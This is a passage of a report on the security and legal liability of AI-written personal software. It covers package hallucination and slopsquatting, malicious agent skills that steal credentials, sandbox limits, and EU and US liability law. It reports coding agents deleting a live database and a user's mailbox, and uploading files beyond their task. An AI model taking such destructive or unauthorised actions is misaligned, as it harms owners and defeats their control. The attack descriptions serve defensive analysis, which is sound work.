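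GitGuardian also examined secrets that attackers had collected from 6,943 machines with a malicious package and left in public. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have left about seven others. Most of these machines were automated build servers, and the rest probably belonged to programmers, who have more keys than a household does.

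### Which limits would have helped

The published accounts of the main incidents are detailed enough to estimate which protections would have worked in each. These estimates are judgements, not test results. A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only the files and services its owner has put there.

| Limit | Grok Build's uploads | Replit's deletion | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
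| Read-only access | No help | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it, along with the tidying she wanted |
| A sandbox with one project in it | Would have confined the upload to that project | No help, as the database belonged to the project | No help, as the mailbox is online |
| Confirmation enforced outside the agent | No help, as the tool uploaded without asking | Would probably have prevented it | Would probably have prevented it |
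| Keys kept away from the code | Would have kept keys out of the upload, unless the agent opened them | No help | No help |
| Credentials that expire | Would have limited how long an uploaded key worked | No help | No help |

No single limit covers all three cases. Read-only access has worked best against agents' mistakes, because it still applies when the model fails to follow an instruction. It is weaker against theft. A thief with a read-only mail token can still read every message it covers and use any password reset links, so the amount of mail the token covers matters as much as what it permits.

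Without any special permission from her mail provider, the maker of the bill tracker can reduce how much mail a stolen token would expose. She can open a second mailbox, set a rule in the first that forwards messages from the companies that bill her, and give the tracker a token for only the second. A thief would then get a few dozen bills instead of years of email, and couldn't reset the passwords of accounts registered to her main address. The rule won't forward the first bill from a new company, so she has to check for those herself.

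Expiry is useful because people often leave leaked credentials active. GitGuardian retested publicly leaked secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64 percent still worked in January 2026. An expiry date would have ended that access without anyone acting. But when the tracker's token expires, the nightly run fails, and the resulting empty list looks much like a month without bills. A tool with an expiring token therefore needs to message its owner when it can't log in.

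A sandbox protects the files outside it, such as the photos and documents in a home folder, by preventing the agent from opening them. Starting the agent in a folder that contains only the current project is simpler and helps against accidents, but an agent with the user's full rights can still open other folders. Blocking unknown internet addresses would have done little against Grok Build, since many of its uploads went through the same address as the conversation with the model. A sandbox also doesn't protect accounts whose keys are inside it. In one of MITRE's cases, OpenClaw was running in a container, a common type of sandbox, but the credentials for the connected services were in the container too. The one-click bug even let an attacker break out of the container.

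The maker can keep keys out of the code by storing them in a password store or a protected setting that the program reads when it runs. Copies of the code then contain no keys. The agent can still get a key if it opens the store while looking for a bug, or if the maker pastes the key into the conversation. To avoid this, the maker can ask the agent to use a made-up key while building the program, then enter the real one herself at the end.

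Confirmation works best when people can judge what they are being asked to approve. An agent building software may ask its user dozens of times in an evening to approve commands she doesn't understand, and she will probably learn to click "allow". But she can check a request to pay the electricity company $84.10 against the bill, and a household might see only a dozen payment requests a month. The request should come from her bank's app, not the tracker. A model can lose an instruction to ask for confirmation, as Yue believes happened to hers, and an attacker can switch off a confirmation setting in the agent, as the OpenClaw bug showed.

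Delaying permanent deletion may protect owners better than asking them to approve it. Replit keeps a removed database for seven days before deleting it permanently, and many mail services also keep deleted messages for a while. An owner who approved the wrong deletion, or was never asked, can still undo it during that time, provided that the agent has no permission to empty the trash.

People give up some of these protections because they are inconvenient. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a user who understands the reasons for separate databases finds them "a little annoying" during active development and asks to have the old setup back. The replies explain how to connect the live app to the development database, which would again let the agent change live data. One thread is not enough to tell how many people do this, but the advice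 is easy to follow. A user who can't judge the advice could also get it from the agent by complaining that the two databases don't match.

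## How far the comparison with the software supply chain holds

An agent that is allowed to install packages can put strangers' code on a computer without the owner choosing it or knowing its name. Professional software also relies heavily on code from other people and companies, who make up the software supply chain. Many warnings about personal software draw on experience with attacks on this supply chain, but the comparison fits some parts of a personal tool much better than others.

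### How one package spreads a flaw and its fix

Programmers publish packages in public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A program lists the packages it needs, and a package manager downloads them. When someone finds a flaw in a package, the repair normally travels in four steps:

1. The package's maintainers correct the code and publish it under a new version number.
2. A public advisory names the package, the affected versions and the corrected one.
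3. Automatic tools compare the advisory with the list of packages in each program and warn the program's developers.
4. The developers install the new version, test their program and release an update.

One repair can reach thousands of programs this way, but so can an attack. Xie notes that on March 31, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios on npm. JavaScript programs use this package to send web requests. A program set to accept any recent version could have received a malicious one the next time somebody installed its packages, but a program with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, would have kept the version it had.

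According to Xie, AI often sets loose version limits and may not create a lockfile, and nobody reviews the scripts that some packages run during installation. Xie doesn't count how often this happens. These gaps probably matter more for hosted apps, which may download their packages again each time they are published. The bill tracker's nightly run uses the copies already on the laptop, which protects it from a malicious update but also keeps it from getting security fixes.

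### What a personal tool inherits

A security professional who blogs as raesene had Claude Code build a program for managing virtual machines (simulated computers). The program works well for raesene, who points out that people who vibe code probably never look at the packages the AI chose. Raesene also doubts that many people outside the security industry would think to check them.

Add-ons that give a coding agent new abilities are another source of outside code, and may bring instructions and scripts from somebody the owner has never heard of. An app builder supplies more, such as a project's starting template, the sign-in system and the database settings. Jha and colleagues also count coding agents as part of the supply chain, because agents now install packages and change programs directly.

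Unlike a package's maintainers, a model supplies each user with a separate program. Two people who ask it for a bill tracker may still get programs with the same mistake. Maintainers can repair a shared mistake in one place, but training a better model doesn't change code the old one has already written.

### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes name packages that nobody has published, which researchers call package hallucination. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. Only about 7 percent of the outputs contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages the task would need. They then checked every name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

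Of 2.23 million package recommendations from AI models, 19.7 percent were for packages that didn't exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The share of nonexistent packages averaged 5.2 percent for commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 percent for open models, which people can download and run themselves.

An invented name usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the agent tries something else. It becomes dangerous if somebody has published a package under that name. The attack, known as slopsquatting, works as follows:

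1. The attacker asks popular models thousands of programming questions and collects the names of packages that don't exist.
2. The attacker publishes malicious packages under some of those names.
3. Another person asks for a similar program, and the model uses the same name again.
4. The package manager finds the attacker's package and installs it, and the malicious code runs.

The third step depends on the model inventing the same name repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. In 43 percent of cases the name came back all ten times, and in 39 percent it never came back. An attacker can therefore find names that recur by asking the same question several times in advance. The attack is harder in practice than this suggests, because the experiment repeated requests word for word, while real users phrase theirs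 differently, and because 81 percent of the invented names were each produced by only one of the models.

Checking that a package exists does not protect users once an attacker has published a package under that name. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model is writing them, which would prevent failed installations and leave attackers fewer new names to collect. This check would also miss a malicious package that had already been published.

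### Newer models and real registrations

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products.

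These rates look much like those of the commercial models in 2024, but the comparison is rough. Churilov took names from install commands and from the lines where code loads a package, rather than asking the models for lists. Small choices of method can also change the rates considerably. Churilov's earlier versions had counted some correct code as invented packages, and fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, which could not look names up first, as many coding agents can.

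Small models that people run on their own computers may invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named didn't exist. Giving the models retrieved information reduced this to 11.5 percent.

Churilov also checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. Of 2,282 names, 25 had become real packages within about six months. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers sometimes reserve such names to keep attackers from using them, so a registration doesn't prove an attack.

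The list of 104 shared names had been public by mistake for most of that time. Only one of them was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect from publication.

About 4.4 percent of package mentions in the test were invented names. If every invented name were equally common, the one known malicious registration would account for roughly one package mention in 50,000, or one in 2,000 if all 22 uninspected packages were malicious too. Either risk is small for one household, but millions of people now have AI write programs.

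The estimate leaves out older malware. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had already removed. Nobody knows whether the attackers got any of these names from a model, and they may have chosen many of them to imitate the names of real packages.

### Malicious skills for agents

Criminals have used add-ons on a much larger scale. Many add-ons are skills, like the one Deng and colleagues tested. The agent follows a skill's instructions and runs its scripts with the agent's own permissions. ClawHub is the main registry of skills for OpenClaw, the personal agent that deleted Yue's mail.

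*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, which Koi Security made public on February 1, 2026. The attackers gave their skills names similar to popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings so that theirs appeared first. Once installed, the skills stole browser passwords, keys for other computers and cryptocurrency wallet data. Within days, researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Attackers needed only a text file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

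Estimates of how many skills are malicious range from 0.2 percent to more than 30 percent. The main counts of confirmed cases are these:

| Where the count appears | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillSieve* (2026), citing an early audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| *MalSkills* (2026) | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% |
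| *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

The first share is so high because 335 of the 341 skills came from ClawHavoc and ClawHub was still small at the time. *SKILLLITE* also cites Cisco's estimate that over 800 malicious skills made up about a fifth of the registry, which implies a total of roughly 4,000. By April ClawHub had more than 66,000 skills. The figure of over 30 percent, from *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026), includes every skill that the platform's own signals marked as suspicious. Such labels are weak evidence, since *MalSkills* reviewed 620 flagged skills by hand and could confirm only 400, partly because many harmless skills also download and run installers.

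The confirmed counts are minimums, since people reviewed only what a detector had flagged. They also don't measure how many computers the skills infected, and the download counts are not a reliable substitute because attackers inflated them.

Registries can remove malicious skills for everyone. By July 15, only 23 of the 627 skills in *From Instructions to Exploits* were still identifiable on ClawHub, all with a warning label. But *Technical Report* (2026) found that attackers republish the same skill under new names. Screening also misses some malicious skills. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that say they check for them.

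Removing a skill from a registry doesn't delete the copies on people's computers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill that attached itself to the agent's start-up routine. Every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the owner never used the skill again.

If the bill tracker is ordinary code, it contains no skills. But its maker could have installed a malicious skill in the agent while building the tracker, and that skill could have copied the mailbox token.

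### Nobody to notify

Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in the package the bill tracker uses to read email, and the maintainers publish a fix the next day. A company with a good inventory of its software components can find every affected program in minutes. But the maker of the tracker doesn't know the package exists. The package's maintainers can't alert her because they don't know she uses it, and the registry has no contact details for her.

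The tracker has no version number. If she gave her sister a copy in March and had the agent repair the original in May, the two programs differ, and the sisters may not be able to tell which one has the repair. Once the family stops using the tracker, its packages keep getting older and nobody has a reason to check them.

Missing a single update may also matter more than it used to, because each update tends to fix more flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises a report which found that developers identify more flaws per release but don't release updates more often.

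At work, someone else may eventually take over the tool. raesene expects many IT teams to be handed personal software to run. He compares it to the "load bearing spreadsheet", which an expert in some other field made and a whole department came to depend on. The teams would at least know that the software exists, though they might have to work out what it contains.

Outsiders can't easily compile the missing inventory. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested internet-reachable servers that connect AI agents to other services. Of 464 servers that responded in one round, 193 were unreachable about three days later. Some may have been down only briefly, but a list of such systems goes out of date within days. It would also leave out tools on private laptops.

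### Why private tools don't appear in Vibe Security Radar

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is the best-known attempt to count real flaws that AI coding tools have caused. For each public security advisory, it looks for the change that fixed the flaw, then searches the project's history for the change that introduced it. If that earlier change has an AI tool's signature, such as a line crediting Claude Code, a language model checks whether the change caused the flaw.

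By March 24, 2026, the project had scanned 46,831 advisories and found 78 such flaws. The search could work only for the 24 percent of advisories that came with a fix, or roughly 11,000. The 78 flaws are about 0.7 percent of those, but this is not the share of flaws that AI causes, because many AI-written changes have no signature and advisories often concern code from before AI tools were common.

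The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. People were also publishing much more AI code, so the rise doesn't show that the code was getting worse. The project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, told the magazine that Claude Code accounted for over 4 percent of public commits on GitHub, and that it leads the count mostly because it always leaves a signature.

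Zhao estimates that the true number in open-source software is five to ten times higher, or about 400 to 700. His example is OpenClaw, a project that relied heavily on vibe coding. It had over 300 advisories, but only about 20 of its flaws could be traced to AI because its developers had removed most of the AI signatures. One project is weak evidence for the size of the estimate, though the true number is surely higher than the count.

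Even the higher number would leave out nearly all personal software. The count includes a flaw only if somebody finds it, the advisory and the fix are public, and the code's history shows that an AI tool was involved. Vibe Security Radar states that it can't cover closed-source code or flaws without a public patch. The bill tracker's code isn't public, and if its maker finds a flaw, she will probably tell no one and just ask the agent to fix it.

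Such records can miss many flaws. In just 200 apps, Deng and colleagues confirmed about 15 times as many flaws as the Radar had found in all its advisories. The public catalogue occasionally covers a pattern across many generated apps, as in the disputed entry for Lovable, CVE-2025-48757, but someone first had to find that pattern in apps that were open to inspection.

In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (2026), Zhao argues that because AI-written code repeats the same flaws, an attacker who finds one flawed pattern can search for it in thousands of repositories. That applies only to published code, and defenders still can't fix every affected program with a single patch.

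### Which parts can be repaired for everyone

How well the comparison with the software supply chain applies to the bill tracker depends on who can repair each part and whether the repair reaches the copy already in use.

| Part | Who else has it | Who can repair it | Does the repair reach the existing tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail package | Every program that uses it | Its maintainers | Only if somebody installs the new version |
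| The hosted database service | The host's other customers | The host | Usually, without the owner doing anything |
| A skill in the coding agent | Everyone who installed it | Its author | Only if the owner updates or deletes her copy |
| The model's habits | Everyone who has it write code | The model's developer | No, only programs it writes later |
| The tracker's own code | Probably nobody | The owner, with an agent's help | Only if she asks for it |

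The comparison is accurate for the package and the database service, which are ordinary shared products. A flaw in either can affect many households at once. The comparison is misleading about how to fix the tracker's own code. If 10,000 trackers lack the same access rule, somebody has to repair 10,000 different programs.

Hosts can do better than this for the apps on their own servers. They know which apps exist, can see which packages those apps use, and can block an attack on all of them at once, as Lovable did with its firewall rules for TanStack Start. So an app builder may maintain a beginner's tool better than she could on her laptop, although the hosted tool is also easier for strangers to reach. But hosts can't safely rewrite the apps' own code across millions of different programs, because most of them probably have no tests to show whether the new version still does what its owner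 wants.

AI could do some of this work one tool at a time. A coding agent can easily read a 200-line program and list its packages, and it can replace a faulty part without waiting for a maintainer. Owners of abandoned programs had no such help in the past. A newer model might also find mistakes that an older one made.

But something has to prompt the maker to ask for an audit, and they have no reason to ask while the tracker works every morning. A monthly reminder would solve this better than giving an agent permanent permission to change the program unattended, which would add other risks.

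A rewrite can also introduce new flaws or lose a correction that the owner made months ago and has forgotten. She should keep the old version and check both versions' lists against real bills before switching.

Checking packages for known flaws is easier and safer than rewriting the tool. It needs little judgement, because a program can compare package names and versions with public advisories. For JavaScript, the free command npm audit does this. The agent can run it for someone who has never opened a terminal. The agent can also save a list of the tool's packages, exact versions, accounts and keys while it still has that information.

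## Who is responsible for harm

When a personal tool causes damage, the person harmed bears the loss unless the law lets them recover it from someone else. Five parties could owe compensation: the person who made the tool, that person's employer, the company that hosts the tool, the app builder, and the developer of the AI model that wrote the code. One company can have several of these roles. Lovable, for example, is both an app builder and a host.

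Responsibility depends on who is harmed, which differs across three versions of the bill tracker. In the first, the tracker harms only its maker. In the second, she publishes its page so that a friend can track his bills too, and strangers read the bills. In the third, she uses it at her job in a small accounting firm, and it leaks customers' invoices. The table gives the likely legal position for each version in the European Union and the United States, though the facts of a real case could change it.

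| Party | Harms only its maker | Leaks a friend's data | Leaks customers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Bears the loss unless she has a claim against a company | May owe the friend compensation | Answers mainly to her employer |
| Employer | No role | No role | Has the main duty to the customers |
| Host | Owes what its contract and consumer law require | Must secure its own systems | Must secure its own systems and keep its contract with the employer |
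| App builder | May owe compensation for some damage in the EU | Has few clear duties for flaws in the app | Has few clear duties beyond its contract |
| Model developer | The same as the app builder if it supplied the coding agent | Has duties if it receives the data | Has duties if it receives the data |

### When the tracker harms only its maker

Suppose the tracker misses a bill and its maker pays a late fee. She might first bring a claim under her contract with the company whose tool wrote the program. Software companies commonly offer their products "as is", without any promise that they work, and cap their liability at what the customer has recently paid. On a free plan, the cap may be close to zero. US courts generally enforce such terms if the customer had fair notice of them.

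Consumers in the EU have somewhat more protection. A 2019 directive requires companies that supply digital content and services to meet consumers' reasonable expectations, including for security, and lets consumers demand a repair or a lower price if they fall short. It is less clear what a consumer can reasonably expect of an app that an AI wrote from her description.

European product law gives people harmed by defective software another way to claim compensation, which a contract can't take away. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer must pay for certain damage from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and replaces a 1985 directive that left doubt about software.

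The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Today's app builders and coding agents are already on the market, so the old law may still govern them at first. But a software update that substantially modifies a product brings it under the new rules, and an app that a builder generates after 8 December is arguably a new product.

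The bigger obstacle is that the European Parliament and Council limited compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. This excludes late fees and money that the tracker sends to the wrong account. If a coding agent deletes her family photos, she could claim the cost of restoring them, unless she can restore them for free from a backup. The deleted Replit database would not have qualified, because it held business records.

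### Could an AI company be the manufacturer?

A claim over the deleted photos would be fairly simple. The coding agent is a product, its developer is the manufacturer, and the agent did the damage directly. It is harder to say who manufactured the bill tracker. If the tracker's code wipes her mailbox three months later, the agent's developer and the maker could both fit the directive's definition of a manufacturer, which includes anyone who develops a product, has one designed, or makes one for their own use.

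The maker has a good defence, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and both terms require a commercial activity. Keeping the tracker at home or giving her sister a copy isn't commercial. Charging for the tracker would be commercial, and even a free app can count if its supply has a business character. The directive also doesn't apply if she publishes the code as free and open-source software outside a commercial activity.

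An app builder can't use that defence as easily, because it supplies hosted apps as a business. It could try two other arguments, the first being that it supplied only code. In the directive's preamble, the European Parliament and Council class "the mere source code of software" as information rather than a product. This argument works better for a coding agent that saves a few files on a laptop than for a builder that also runs the finished app.

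The builder's second defense is that the customer asked for the app as it is. A company that makes a component isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. If a court treated the AI's code as a component of the customer's product, the builder could blame the defect on the customer's requests. But Deng and colleagues traced most flaws in deployed apps to security rules that nobody had mentioned, and the builder can't easily blame those flaws on the customer's instructions.

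The claimant would also have to show that the app was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Several of the directive's rules would help her:

- A court must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. A company that advertises to people who can't program would have trouble arguing that they should have read the code.
- Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe.
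- A security vulnerability can be a defect, and the company's liability doesn't shrink because a criminal exploited it. It can shrink if the injured person was careless, for example by not installing an update.
- The company can escape if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A missing access rule is a textbook mistake, so this defence would rarely fit.
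- A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the case is still too technical for the claimant to prove, she may need to show only that a defect was likely.

A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise later in software under its control, including a lack of necessary security updates. A host that can change the running app probably has that control. The developer of a coding agent has much less control over a script on someone's laptop. All of this is an interpretation of the text, which no court has yet applied.

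### Unfinished national laws and the Cyber Resilience Act

The directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Some will have caught up in the autumn, but several are likely to be late.

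A delay matters to someone with a claim because, under general EU law, she normally can't enforce an untransposed directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Small differences between countries will remain even after all of them have transposed the directive. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) describes one that could affect a hobbyist who starts selling software. The directive lets a small software firm agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer won't reclaim compensation from the firm. The German and Slovak drafts leave this rule out, and Germany considers its contract law sufficient.

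The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies without national legislation, sets security requirements that products must meet even if nobody has been hurt. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. From 11 December 2027, when the main requirements take effect, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and their manufacturers must provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

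This act also applies only to commercial supply, so it doesn't cover a private bill tracker. It probably covers a coding agent that people install on their computers. It mostly doesn't cover services that people use only in a web browser, unless they help a covered product work. So its requirement for secure defaults may not apply to the most important setting for published apps, which controls who can open them.

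A company that ignores the Cyber Resilience Act may find it harder to defend against a later damages claim, although the act itself provides no compensation. Under the new product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question.

### When the tracker leaks a friend's data

Product law does little to help the friend whose bills strangers have read. The European Parliament and Council distinguish a data leak from the destruction of data and leave privacy infringements to other laws. The main one in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which may not apply to the maker.

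Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts a person who handles data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, an explanatory paragraph, gives letters, address books and social networking as examples, as long as they are unconnected to professional or commercial activity. A bill tracker that only the household uses fits this well, even though the mailbox contains many messages from other people.

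The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, took a computer course and then made web pages at home for people preparing for confirmation. She described 18 colleagues and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working half time. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that her pages were not a private or family activity, because an indefinite number of people could read them on the internet.

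František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put up a camera after attacks on his house. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. In 2014 the court ruled that he couldn't rely on the exemption either, because the camera covered a public space. The court added that the law could still take account of his interest in protecting his family and property. Both rulings concerned an older directive with the same exemption.

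Lindqvist, much like a maker of personal software, was a well-meaning amateur who wasn't seeking profit. If the maker of the tracker publishes it with her friend's bills in it and lets anyone open it, her position is close to Lindqvist's, though Lindqvist meant the public to read her pages. It isn't settled whether someone who leaves a database open by mistake loses the exemption. The court's reasoning depended on who could reach the data, which favours the friend, but a judge might be reluctant to treat a misconfigured household tool as a publication.

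A person whose software uses personal data outside the GDPR's household exemption is a data controller, the regulation's term for whoever decides why and how to use the data, even if she earns nothing from it. A parent who makes a free app for a sports club and stores the children's allergies in it is probably a controller too, because a club is not a household. Among other things, a controller must have a legal ground for using the data, tell people how it is used and protect it. She must normally report a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. For a minor violation of the rules, regulators can give a private person a reprimand instead of a fine.

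The friend can also claim compensation, including for distress. After hackers stole millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear of the data being misused can count as damage. The friend would have to show that he suffered such damage.

Under Recital 18, the GDPR's household exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for household activities, so a host must secure its own systems even when its customer is exempt. The same applies to a model developer that receives the friend's bills because the tracker sends each message to a language model. But the duty to design data protection into a system falls on the controller, and Recital 78 only encourages software producers to help. If a builder writes an app without an access rule and the app works as coded, the GDPR therefore places responsibility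 first on the customer, who couldn't have written the rule herself.

In the United States, the friend would probably sue for negligence. He would have to show that somebody had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and so caused him harm that the law recognises. A court would compare the maker with a reasonable person in her position, not with a security engineer. She might not be negligent if she missed an obscure database setting, but she might well be if she published the software after a security scan had reported a critical problem, which Lovable allows.

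Harm is often the hardest part to prove. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone is generally not enough to claim damages in federal court. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The friend never accepted the builder's terms, so the disclaimers in them don't bind him, but he would still have to persuade a court that the builder owed him a duty even though it had never dealt with him. The terms may also require the maker to reimburse the builder for claims about her app.

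### When the tracker leaks customers' data

Once the accounting firm uses the tracker for its business, no household exemption applies. In the EU the firm is normally the controller, even if one employee made the tool and told nobody. In a 2024 case against the German legal database company juris, the Court of Justice ruled that a controller can't avoid liability just by showing that an employee ignored its instructions. In the Bulgarian case, it held that the controller has to prove its security was adequate, although a successful attack doesn't prove otherwise. A firm will struggle to prove this for a tool it doesn't know exists.

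The firm also needs a contract with any company that processes the customers' data for it. An employee who signs up for an app builder with a personal account may bypass any agreement her employer has. She risks discipline, but the customers would normally claim compensation from the firm. Many countries limit how much an employer can then recover from an employee for ordinary carelessness.

In the United States, responsibility also falls first on the employer, because employers are generally liable for what staff do as part of their jobs. *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) concerned the theft of about 62,000 employees' data from a medical centre. Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer that collects such data and stores it on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it. The court also allowed the claim for financial losses. The ruling concerned employees' data and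 binds courts only in Pennsylvania, but much of its reasoning would also apply to customers' invoices.

Other duties depend on the business and the data:

- The health privacy law HIPAA applies to most healthcare providers, to insurers, and to companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital needs a special contract before its staff put patient data into an app builder. HIPAA doesn't apply to a person who stores her own test results in a tool at home.
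- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2015, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, that these can include poor data security. An app builder that promised more security than it provided could also face an FTC case.
- The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many health apps that HIPAA doesn't, so a hobbyist who publishes a symptom diary should check whether it applies to her.
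- Every state has a law on notifying people about data breaches.

None of these cases involved software written by AI, and no court appears to have issued a final judgment on who pays when an AI-written personal tool fails. In an early ruling on AI products, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed in May 2025. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a teenager who died after long conversations with the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective. The ruling makes it easier to argue that an AI service is a product, but a company that offers an AI app builder could reply that its customer designed the app.

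### Proposals to make AI developers liable

Some American proposals would shift more liability to AI developers. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private individuals sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. The text the committee published defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system, including for personal purposes. The maker of the bill tracker would fit this definition, so she could have a legal role of her own.

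Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, also a draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November and were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In that announcement, Jacobs mentioned civil penalties, which would normally go to the government and not to victims.

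If Congress passed such a rule, it would apply to an agent that deletes a friend's files by itself. It might not apply when a stranger exploits a missing access control months later, because the stranger then commits the harmful act. The maker of the first tracker might get nothing, since she is the user and not a third party.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill for US states that would treat the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer unless somebody else alters the model in a substantial and unforeseeable way. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable to the victim, and each one's share would depend on how much it contributed to the harm. The bill would void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. This would help an app builder that relies on another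 company's model, but it wouldn't cancel the terms that a private customer accepts.

### What the platforms say they owe

App builders mostly place responsibility for an app's data on the customer. Lovable disputes CVE-2025-48757, the vulnerability catalogue entry about missing database rules in its customers' apps. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, Lovable disputes the entry because each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also publishes a copy of the entry, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), which still included the note about Lovable's dispute after an update in April 2026.

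Matt Palmer, who works for Lovable's competitor Replit, reported the flaw. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) identifies the same division of duties as the problem. Lovable's apps do much of their work in the visitor's browser and leave sign-in and storage to outside services, which he argues "shifts the security burden to the implementor of the application". Palmer has a commercial interest in criticising Lovable, but his description matches how these apps work. The design also makes Lovable's customers depend on a database rule that Lovable's own AI was supposed to write.

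When RedAccess reported thousands of exposed apps in May 2026, the companies that responded put responsibility for the apps' settings on users. Masad, Replit's chief executive, told Axios that users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. A Base44 spokesperson said that a public app, like any public web page, is not a breach just because people can see it. Netlify didn't respond. According to eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* (2026), Lovable said that an app's developer is responsible for its configuration, and Base44 said that it gives users the tools to set security themselves.

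Base44's comparison fits a shop's landing page, but it doesn't fit the couple whose holiday planner was open to strangers, unless they knew it was open. One click is easy, but the user has to realise that she needs to make it. Dor Zvi of RedAccess told Axios that his mother builds with Lovable and that he doesn't expect her to think about role-based access, which gives each kind of user different rights.

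Platforms accept responsibility for some of what they host. RedAccess found phishing sites on Lovable that imitated Bank of America, FedEx and other companies, and Lovable began to review and remove them. A host can therefore inspect and take down a customer's app when it has a reason to. But even careful customers can't make up for a platform that doesn't act when someone reports a problem. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the ticket from the person who had alerted the company was closed without a response.

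### Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost

Deng and colleagues argue that users remain responsible for an app's quality, security review, deployment and maintenance, even though they may lack the ability to handle them. The agent does most of the design and programming, and the user may contribute little more than a description. Deng and colleagues want agent developers to turn common unstated requirements into rules that software can check at every stage. They also want the agent to confirm, before an app goes online, that the published code contains no secret files and that default passwords have been changed.

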